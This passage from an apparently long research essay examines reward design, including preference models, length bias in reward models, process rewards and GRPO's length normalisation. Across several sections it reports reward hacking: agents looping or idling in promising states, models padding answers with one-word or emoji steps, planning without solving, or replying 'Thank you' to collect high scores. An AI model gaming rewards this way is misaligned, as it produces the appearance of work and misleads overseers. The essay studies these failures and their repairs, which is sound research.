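A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. Workers still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more from start to end, with correlations of at least 0.3.

The choice of account mattered less for the final policies. With about 180 judgements or more, reward functions fitted under either account always led to near-optimal driving. With fewer than 100, those fitted under regret did so more often. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help partial return, and without that batch the partial-return policies did worse than random driving.

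In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare segments of behaviour in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judgements moved towards regret or partial return when people were shown that measure for each segment, and also when they were taught to calculate it. Changing the question's wording had weaker effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group.

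Untrained people's judgements again tended to follow regret. In one experiment, they fitted regret better than the judgements of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. In this set-up, however, both segments in each pair start from the same state, so the value of that state cancels out of the comparison. These tests can show that people care where a segment ends, but they provide little evidence about whether people make allowances for a bad start.

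The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that judges know the best possible play. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, which assumes only that a judge can foresee how the policy being shown would continue. Another option is to compare complete episodes. If nothing is random and both episodes begin in the same state, regret and partial return rank them identically. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole episodes for this reason, although doing so makes it harder to tell which step led to the preference.

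Most language model training is close to this simple case, because both answers follow the same prompt and the judge sees each answer in full. The two accounts differ again if judges compare pieces of a long conversation or of an agent's work.

### When regret passes for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a designer gets by assuming partial return when people judge by regret. The fitted function is an estimate of each action's advantage under the best policy. Without randomness or discounting, that advantage is

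$$A^*(s,a)=r+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential, so a perfect fit leaves the best policy unchanged. It also makes learning faster, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

When preferences compare segments of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison, so an imperfect fit can get that constant wrong. This error can change whether the agent gets more reward by finishing the task. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, bumping into a wall wastes a step and so has an advantage of −1. If the fitted reward for every step is 1.1 higher than the advantage, each bump earns 0.1, and an agent that bumps into the wall forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

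In 1,080 simulated runs on small grid tasks, Knox and colleagues compared this use of the fitted function with taking the action it scored highest. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, which did better depended, as predicted, on whether some loop had a positive total reward and on whether finishing was the right thing to do. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, where every reward is zero, brought the constant closer to its correct value but did not completely remove the error.

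### Judges who remember

Both accounts assume that a judge's view of a step depends only on the situation at that step. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, drop this assumption. Their judge carries a memory $h$ through the episode and gives it a total score of

$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

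where δ is the rule that updates the memory. The memory might hold a fact that the agent's observations leave out, or it might be the judge's mood after watching the earlier steps. Early and colleagues fitted $R$, δ and the initial memory together from the total scores alone, using a type of neural network that passes a memory from step to step.

In one of their five tasks, a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already picked up a key, but the agent observes only its position. A reward model without memory predicted the total scores with a mean squared error of 7.76. The model with memory that did best overall reduced the error to 0.39. Its memory held only two numbers, which clearly separated episodes with the key from episodes without it.

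Another version predicted the running score and used the change in that prediction as each step's reward. It matched the totals slightly better, with an error of 0.36, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model with no memory. As in scheduling, rewards can add up to the right total and still be assigned to the wrong steps.

Agents trained on the best version's rewards, with its memory added to their observations, performed almost as well as agents trained on the true rewards and memory, and outperformed them on two tasks. On most measures, this version stayed more accurate than the memoryless one with clean labels until Early and colleagues had swapped at least 30% of its labels.

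All these labels came from programs, so the experiments don't show how human judges use the past. The method also doesn't distinguish good reasons for using the past from bad ones. The fitted memory records that an agent holds the key if judges reward that, but it also records a long struggle if that impresses them.

### Rewards for length

In language models, the most visible sign of effort is length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues drew attention to reward models that gave longer responses higher scores, and to the wordy language models that resulted. Developers have since trained newer reward models to avoid this, and have sometimes overcorrected.

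Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the effect in five reward models while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem, they used a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but usually did so once the correct answer was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on several newer models, which sometimes scored the shorter wrong answer above the padded correct one.

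To correct this, Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a reward model's internal activations for padded and for concise correct answers, and removed that direction from its activations. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a general test of reward models, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

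Training against an uncorrected reward model can still lengthen answers a great deal. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, doubled the average answer of the language model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the rewards to take account of length kept the average at 1,178, while the score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. That gain was at least comparable to the gain from standard training, so most of the extra text was unnecessary for a high score. (The loss function itself can also affect length, as the next section explains.)

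Penalising every token is the obvious remedy, but it can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model, with three sizes of penalty and four runs of each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

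Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models also already favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that when the correct answer expressed doubt, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The length penalty therefore shifted training towards confidence, another feature that the reward model overvalued.

A correction can also appear to work because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested an earlier method that removes the overall relation between length and reward. Across all prompts, the method cut the average correlation strength from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in training, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found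 none with enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without creating another. Twelve did show better results after training or selection, but their evaluations covered too few of the other features.

### Effort that helps and effort on display

A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. A worked solution lets the reader check the result, and a beginner may learn more from the 477-word version than from the short one. Fein and colleagues therefore count a reward model's sensitivity to length as a fault only when extra words change its choice between a right answer and a wrong one.

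Abandoned lines of reasoning are a clearer case of effort without benefit. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined the written reasoning of ten models on mathematics and science problems. Harder problems call for more reasoning, but among attempts at the same problem, the shorter ones were more often correct. The proportion of failed steps predicted errors better than length did. Failed steps are sunk costs, and a judge who credits them as diligence is rewarding a sign that the model is struggling. The finding is a correlation, though. A model that is stuck will write more, and cutting its reasoning short won't necessarily correct its answer.

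This kind of display can also influence AI judges. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weak judges often overrate a wrong answer merely because fluent reasoning accompanies it. Strong judges use the reasoning more selectively, but a polished and misleading argument can still deceive them. Hiding the reasoning would prevent this, but it would also remove evidence that can expose a wrong answer.

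Whether effort improves a text also depends on who reads it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), long reasoning from the model R1 was the best material for training other models, but people rated it the hardest to follow and the most mentally demanding. Designers should therefore reward different qualities in text meant for training than in text meant for customers.

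### Rewarding the means

Effort is normally a means to a good answer. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a reward function that treats a means as an end can lead to very bad outcomes. The reward they study is mistimed in the opposite direction, since it credits benefits that a judge expects to follow rather than costs already incurred.

Their example has three states. In the *common state*, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving it to the *instrumental state*, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the *goal*, which gives a large reward once and sends it back to the common state.

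Suppose that an attempt to leave succeeds 1% of the time and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields 99, or 0.97 per step. If a faulty reward function gives 5 in the instrumental state, cycling yields 105 over 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

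A much smaller distortion is enough to make the agent stay. If the faulty reward is a weighted average of the true reward and each state's long-run value, then with these numbers the agent stays when the weight on value is just over 2%.

Fitting a reward model to comparisons can fully produce this fault. Suppose judges compare single moves from the same state, counting both the reward they see and the value of the state where each move ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward model that scores only states, and assumes the judges compare partial returns, then learns the value function up to a constant.

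Regret-based judgements were much safer because the advantage subtracts the value of the state that the agent leaves. If the agent waits in a promising state, that state's value is both added and subtracted, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. When the value function is used as the reward, the value is added at every step and never subtracted. The subtracted term is backward-looking, but here it prevents the agent from gaining reward by waiting.

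Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't visit some high-reward states often, and other states are promising and easy to revisit but have a true reward well below average. Their proofs that the agent ends up with the worst possible result cover only the three-state example, but they also cite a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by other researchers, a learned reward function rewarded progress up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward model rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, the therapist gets more reward by repeating short exercises than by curing the patient, who would then leave.

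Visible effort could have both features in a long task where a reward model scores every step. An agent can hand in the finished work only once, but it can always run another check. A single score at the end makes this less likely, because another check then adds reward only if it raises the final score. It would raise that score if the reward model favoured length.

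## Credit for earlier steps in training reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, designers can avoid a reward model's bias toward length by using an *outcome reward* of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This single number covers a text of perhaps several thousand tokens and doesn't show where the working went wrong. A *process reward* scores each step of the working, but many also credit a step for the quality of earlier steps.

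### Value and progress

Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. Many designers instead have a model finish the answer several times from the *prefix*, the part already written, and count how often it reaches the correct answer. They then train a *process reward model* to predict that success rate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and every step so far. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the latest step scores 0.75.

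Let $V_t$ be the chance of success after step $t$. Then

$$V_t=V_{t-1}+(V_t-V_{t-1}).$$

The first part was fixed before the model wrote step $t$, so it is a backward-looking term. The second part is the change the step made. Scoring by *value* uses $V_t$, and scoring by *progress* uses only the change.

Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6, and a step in another answer raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. If steps are rewarded by value, the chance of success after the step, the harmful step gets the higher reward (0.6 versus 0.5) because it is also credited for the steps before it. If they are rewarded by progress, the change in that chance, the harmful step gets −0.2 and the helpful one gets +0.3.

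The two methods always rank steps that continue the same prefix in the same order. If three possible next steps lead from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, scoring by progress subtracts 0.8 from each and leaves their order unchanged. The rankings can differ only when the designer compares steps from different prefixes or adds up the scores of several steps.

Progress is harder to measure, because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. With 16 continuations from each prefix, the step from 0.8 to 0.6 will look like an improvement about 7% of the time.

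### The case for rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that process rewards should measure progress. They begin with beam search, which extends several prefixes by a few candidate steps each and keeps the most promising results. In their example, which has room for two prefixes, ranking by value keeps a step that lowered its prefix's chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised its prefix's chance by 0.20.

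Keeping the prefix with the better odds is reasonable if the search is about to end. Setlur and colleagues argue that ranking by value limits exploration early in a search, because it fills the beam with continuations of one promising opening, and the search may never try the approach that would have worked. They therefore score prefixes by value plus a multiple of progress.

They also measure progress with a different policy, the *prover*. In reinforcement learning, measuring progress by the model's own chance of success adds nothing new, because policy-gradient methods already weight each step by its advantage. A very weak prover fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so neither can be used to measure progress. One option in between is to let the model try $K$ times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$,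 this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For the step that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5, a prover with four tries goes from 0.59 to 0.94, so the measured progress is 0.35. With 32 tries, it is less than 0.001.

The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH, a set of competition problems. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than generating complete answers and picking one with an outcome reward model. It also used computing power eight times as efficiently as beam search by value alone. In reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% and cut the number of samples needed for training to about a sixth.

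These results support adding a prover's progress to the model's own value, but they don't isolate the effect of subtracting the value from before each step. The value came from the model being trained and the progress from the prover, so the combined score also contained information that value alone lacked. Setlur and colleagues did try a strong prover's value as the reward in reinforcement learning. The models learned to rephrase the question without solving it, because a strong prover can still solve a restated problem.

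Progress can also cancel out in training. Without discounting, the progress of all the steps adds up to the final outcome minus the chance of success at the start, so adding it to the return would teach the model nothing beyond the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues avoid this by letting each step's progress affect only the update for that step. But the value subtracted to calculate progress is then just a baseline, so scoring steps by value would push the model in the same direction on average. They acknowledge this equivalence for an idealised update that considers every possible step. In real training, which samples only a few steps, the subtraction reduces noise.

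Li and colleagues later found value scores useful for choosing between finished answers. They had a model answer each illustrated mathematics question 16 times and picked the answer with the highest average step score. With three different scoring models, this improved accuracy by 4.6 to 7.8 points over a single attempt. Taking the reliability of each score into account added another 1.3 to 3.4 points. Averaging removes the advantage of having more steps, but it still rewards high early scores. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.70 and is chosen over one with scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which averages 0.57, although the second answer is more likely to be correct. Li and colleagues did not compare value with progress.

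Training on process rewards has been less reliable. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes training with step scores from AI judges, from rules that checked intermediate results, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None helped in tests with three model sizes and two datasets. These scores did not estimate the chance of success, so the failures don't show whether value or progress is the better reward.

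### How summed scores pay for extra steps

If the reward for each step is its value, a step that changes nothing receives $V_{t-1}$ again, because the reward includes the backward-looking term at every step. If the chance of success stays at 90%, five steps receive a total of 4.5 and fifty receive 45. The model therefore gets more reward by postponing its answer, like the agent on the ladder that got more by staying in a promising place than by reaching the goal.

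Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this in training. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added summed process rewards, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and later fell further. The model had learned to write very many short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one answer, such steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the return reached 146.

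The process reward model gave these steps low scores, but any positive score made another step worthwhile. A fixed penalty per step doesn't solve this, because every step that scores above the penalty still adds to the return. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, the padded versions still had higher returns under a fixed penalty. Dividing the total score by the number of steps also failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

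### Three repairs

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.4. Extra steps can therefore never increase the return. But if the scores reflect the whole prefix, one early mistake lowers every later score, so the model is penalised for it again at each step. This gives the model a reason to stop early instead of looking for the error, much as the hourly charge made the pump robot give up.

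The second repair, *Delta*, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step earns nothing from the process reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. If $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and there are $K$ steps, the rewards from step $k$ onwards add up to

$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_k.$$

The credit for each step is therefore its own score, however many steps follow.

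Delta takes differences, but it still credits each step with its value. To credit progress, it would have to subtract the previous score. The step from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore gets 0.6, and the step from 0.2 to 0.5 gets 0.5. PPO then subtracts the return it expects from each prefix, which makes these credits close to progress.

Delta also depends on when the deduction is made, which Gao and colleagues don't state explicitly. Delta deducts the score of step $k$ from the reward for step $k-1$ and adds it back from step $k$ onwards, so the score cancels over a whole answer. But the update for step $k$ counts only rewards from that step onwards, so it leaves out the deduction. Unlike an ordinary past reward, this deduction depends on the present step, and the model can learn from the score only because the update omits the deduction.

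*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

The table compares the four methods on an answer whose steps score 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, with a threshold of 0.7 for Clip. It leaves out the reward for a correct answer. The last column shows how the whole answer's process reward would change if the model added an idle fifth step that also scored 0.4.

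| Method | Credit for step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Effect of an idle step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Clip | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Clip brought accuracy back to 30.3%, Delta to 30.7%, and both together to 31.4%. These methods reversed the loss in accuracy, but the best result was less than one percentage point above that from training on correct answers alone. The combination also improved five other Qwen models on nearly every measure.

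Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on steps marked by people and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The reward model gave high scores to opening steps that planned the solution and low scores to steps that attempted it, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything.

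Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average score of 49.3 for this version and 48.3 for training on correct answers alone, but the five scores they list for the minimum version also average 48.3. Combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from AMC23, where the combined version scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions averaged between 45 and 46. The clearer benefit was speed, since the versions with process rewards reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in only about 30% as many training steps.

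Taking the minimum instead encourages fewer steps, because each step is another chance of a low score. After about 270 training steps without checked answers, the model began to reply with phrases such as "Thank you", or with nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it read each answer from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow.

The choice of baseline can also reduce the number of steps a model writes. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average score per step from every step's reward. Because the algorithm summed the rewards of all later steps, the return included the baseline once for each remaining step. If the average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1.0 and a two-step answer loses 0.2. The model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

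### Dividing by length in GRPO

Outcome rewards avoid these problems of step scores, but some training algorithms distribute the reward in a way that depends on an answer's length. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

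Every token in an answer gets the answer's advantage, divided by the number of tokens. In a wrong answer of 100 tokens, each token therefore carries a penalty of 0.0058. In a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, it carries a tenth of that. Adding up the updates for an answer's tokens gives

$$\frac{A}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage, $L$ its length and $o_t$ its tokens. This is the update that an ordinary policy-gradient method would make if the answer's reward were $A/L$. Correct answers then do better by being short, and wrong answers do better by being long. If the model makes a mistake at token 100 and writes another 900 tokens, it cuts the penalty on the mistaken tokens by 90%, even if the extra text does nothing to correct the mistake.

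*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) identified this bias. Training on outcome rewards had made DeepSeek's R1-Zero model give steadily longer answers, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues suspected that the division by length was partly responsible. They removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO.

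Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both at first, then levelled off under Dr. GRPO but kept growing under GRPO after the reward had nearly stopped improving. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. The experiment removed the divisions by answer length and by standard deviation together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but the division by standard deviation only changes the weight of whole questions. Liu and colleagues also found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not.

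*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Wrong answers grew much longer when training used both correct and wrong answers, but not when it used only correct ones. They attribute this to the combination of giving every token equal credit and dividing by length. Equal credit alone is probably not enough, since Dr. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The two models may also have failed on different questions. The model trained only on correct answers solved 54% of the test problems and the GRPO model solved 71%, so the GRPO model's remaining errors were probably on harder problems.

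### How large the length bias is

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias is minor in GRPO. They reason that the positive and negative advantages in each group add up to zero, so the push towards shorter correct answers roughly offsets the push towards longer wrong ones. They did not test this by training GRPO with and without the division.

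They find a much stronger effect in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that checks each whole answer, rather than each token, to see whether an update would move the model too far. GSPO discards answers that fail this test, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong answers than correct ones, so the push towards brevity dominates. When they trained a vision-language model with both methods under otherwise identical conditions, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

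Their repair multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. On test questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 3,940 tokens per answer with the repair and 2,611 without it. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 with it and 6,757 without it. The repair also raised average accuracy, from 37.3% to 41.3% for the smaller model and from 68.0% to 80.0% for the larger. Adding a set of harder mathematics problems to the training questions stopped the vision-language model's answers from shrinking, even with unmodified GSPO.

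Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran another check on GRPO in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on its correct answers or only on its wrong ones, so that the two kinds of update could not offset each other. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition reached 35.0% with wrong answers alone and 34.0% with correct answers alone. Without the division by length, accuracy was 33.2% with wrong answers and 33.7% with correct ones, and their conclusions about the two kinds of training still held.

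They compared accuracy and did not report answer lengths, but one result hints that the division did not make answers much longer. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens lowered the accuracy of the model trained on wrong answers by 5.3 points with the division and 4.9 points without it. A large increase in length should have made that difference noticeably bigger. The bias in GRPO may therefore have little effect on accuracy even where it lengthens wrong answers, as it did in the experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

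### Penalties for overlong answers

Many designers also penalise length in the reward itself. Liu, Yin and colleagues set a limit of 32,768 tokens for their text models, with a penalty that starts at 28,672 tokens and rises linearly to 0.3 at the limit. A correct answer earns 1, plus up to 0.5 for following the required format.

Such a penalty can influence any token that affects the answer's final length, including the first. Suppose a model has written 20,000 tokens and can either finish in another 5,000 or check every case in another 11,000. Checking every case would bring the total to 31,000 tokens and incur a penalty of 0.17, so the penalty affects the choice at 20,000 tokens, long before it applies.

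Once the model has written 30,720 tokens, it has already incurred a penalty of 0.15, and only the remaining 0.15 can affect what it writes next. Another 1,000 tokens would add 0.07 to the penalty. If the format reward is not at stake, they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 7 percentage points. A penalty based on final length therefore doesn't make the model give up because of what it has already written.

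GRPO and GSPO nevertheless include the sunk part of the penalty in the update for every token, because their baseline depends only on the question. For token 30,721, the 0.15 is noise that averages out over many samples. A learned baseline that also depends on the prefix, as in PPO, could remove it.

The division by length can also outweigh this penalty, so that the algorithm pushes harder against a short wrong answer than against an overlong one. Suppose a group has two correct answers and six wrong ones, and one of the wrong answers reaches the length limit and so has a reward of −0.3. The group average is 0.21, so the overlong answer is 0.51 below average and the other wrong answers are 0.21 below. After division by length, the penalty per token is 0.000016 for the overlong answer and 0.00021, about 14 times as much, for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

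Other penalties apply at every length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several. One of them, RLOO-LP, reduces the reward for a correct answer according to how long it is compared with other correct answers to the same question. The reduction is at most α, so if α is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Another, ALP, gives

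$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}-\beta L\max(p,1/G),$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's $G$ answers that are correct. With β = 0.00001 and eight answers per question, a 10,000-token answer loses 0.0875 if seven of the eight are correct but only 0.0125 if one is. The penalty is therefore strongest on easy questions.

A small penalty can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, four with a reward of 0.99 and four slightly longer ones with 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as four correct and four wrong answers would get. Without the length penalty, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from these answers. Mu and colleagues found that more than half the questions in two common training sets gave either all correct or all wrong answers.

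Moderate length penalties can improve accuracy as well as shorten answers. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with penalties of different strengths and often found the highest accuracy at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the best ALP setting scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the unpenalised model scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000.

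Longer reasoning still had some benefit. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that the most common answer was correct more often as average length increased, even where the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. The answers had also become more scattered. Designers therefore have less reason to penalise length in a system that takes a majority vote over many answers than in one that gives a single answer.

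## When the past should count, and what the agent must then observe

A penalty for overlong answers depends partly on tokens the model has already written, and a designer with a real length limit has good reason to use such a penalty. The past is also relevant to several other aims, because it changes how much the next step matters or how that step is likely to turn out. In such cases the agent has to observe the relevant part of the past, but some published designs leave it out of the agent's observations.

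### People who have already waited a long time

A designer may believe that the eleventh minute of a wait is worse than the first. If the harm of waiting $w$ minutes is $w^2$, one more minute adds 1 for somebody who has just arrived and 21 for somebody who has waited ten minutes. The ten minutes are sunk, but the extra harm of the eleventh is still avoidable, so priority for the second person is what the designer wants. (Charging accumulated waiting at every step has a similar quadratic effect, whether or not the designer wants it.)

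*Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 1990s paper by Crites and Barto, used squared waits to keep waits low and also serve people fairly. The average squared wait equals the square of the average plus the variance, so it penalises both long waits and unequal ones. Two waits of 10 seconds have squares that add up to 200, while waits of 1 and 18 seconds have a lower average but squares that add up to 325.

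They simulated a ten-storey building with four elevators during the afternoon rush to the lobby. The table compares their best controller with three conventional ones.

| Controller | Average wait (s) | Average squared wait | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector-based, similar to many real systems | 21.4 | 674 | 1.12% |
| Priority to whoever has waited longest | 19.1 | 534 | 0.89% |
| Fastest way to empty the building | 15.1 | 338 | 0.25% |
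| Learned, one network per elevator | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |

Always serving the longest-waiting passenger first did badly even at preventing long waits, probably because elevators passed nearer passengers on the way. A learned controller can weigh one person's long wait against the extra waiting that serving them first would cause everyone else.

Squaring doesn't guarantee that nobody waits very long, though. Crites and Barto tested the same learned controller with two extra passengers a minute going up from the lobby, traffic that was not in its training, and 1.4% of waits exceeded a minute. Under a conventional controller, 0.5% did, although the average wait was a second longer. Crites and Barto never trained a controller on plain waiting time, so their results don't show how much of the fairness came from squaring.

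The charge they describe is in fact steeper than their objective. It applies the squared wait at every instant, and over a wait of $w$ seconds that adds up, before discounting, to

$$\int_0^w \tau^2\,d\tau=\frac{w^3}{3}.$$

A 60-second wait therefore incurs 27 times the penalty of a 20-second one, whereas squaring the total wait would make it 9 times. Penalising each instant at a rate of $2\tau$ would give a total of exactly $w^2$.

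*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu et al., 2026) tested steeper penalties for long waits on a simulated 750-metre campus street with one junction and several pedestrian crossings. The baseline penalty multiplies the longest current wait at each location by the length of the queue. A linearly increasing penalty cut the longest vehicle wait by 21.6% but the longest pedestrian wait by only 1.0%, while an exponentially increasing penalty cut them by 31.8% and 17.8%. Since the baseline already counted the longest wait, the experiment compares stronger weights on past waiting with a weaker one and doesn't test a penalty that ignores it.

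Total waiting also fell, by about half for vehicles under both versions. Giving extra weight to the worst waits should increase the average wait somewhat, so the baseline controller was probably far from the best one available, and part of the improvement may come from a reward that was easier to learn from.

Two details of the design work against its purpose. Poudel and colleagues clip the reward at −2,500. If the junction has four approaches and the simulator counts waits in seconds, five queueing cars with a longest wait of 25 seconds almost reach that limit, and beyond it further waiting adds no penalty. The controller also observes only the last second of signals and occupied areas, so it can't tell a car that has waited 5 seconds from one that has waited 60. Crites and Barto, by contrast, gave their controllers the time since each button was pressed.

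### When time spent predicts time left

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people often have rational grounds for reacting to past spending, because it carries information, affects their reputation, or uses up limited money and time.

The information argument depends on the *hazard*, the chance that a project succeeds in the next period given that it hasn't succeeded yet. According to an earlier version of their paper, which the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes, past investment is irrelevant only if the hazard is exactly constant. The original pump was such a case, with a 50% chance every hour. Suppose instead that half of all pumps are sound, with that 50% chance, and half have a hidden crack that cuts it to 10%. Each failure makes a crack more likely:

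| Failed hours | Chance that the pump is sound | Chance of success in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |

An hour of repair costs 1. A repaired pump earns 6 and a scrapped one earns 1, so another hour is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. The robot should scrap the pump after two failures. It can learn this from the ordinary reward if it can count its failures. A penalty for hours worked would only distort the calculation.

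Past waiting can also be a reason to carry on. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* (Lempert, McGuire and colleagues, 2017) uses a laboratory task in which a token on a screen becomes worth 10 cents after a random delay. The player can abandon the token at any time for a new one, and a two-second pause separates the tokens. In one version, the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 seconds, so after 10 seconds the player has 5 more to wait on average, and after 18 seconds only 1. In the other version, most tokens reach 10 cents almost at once, and the rest usually take over 40 seconds.

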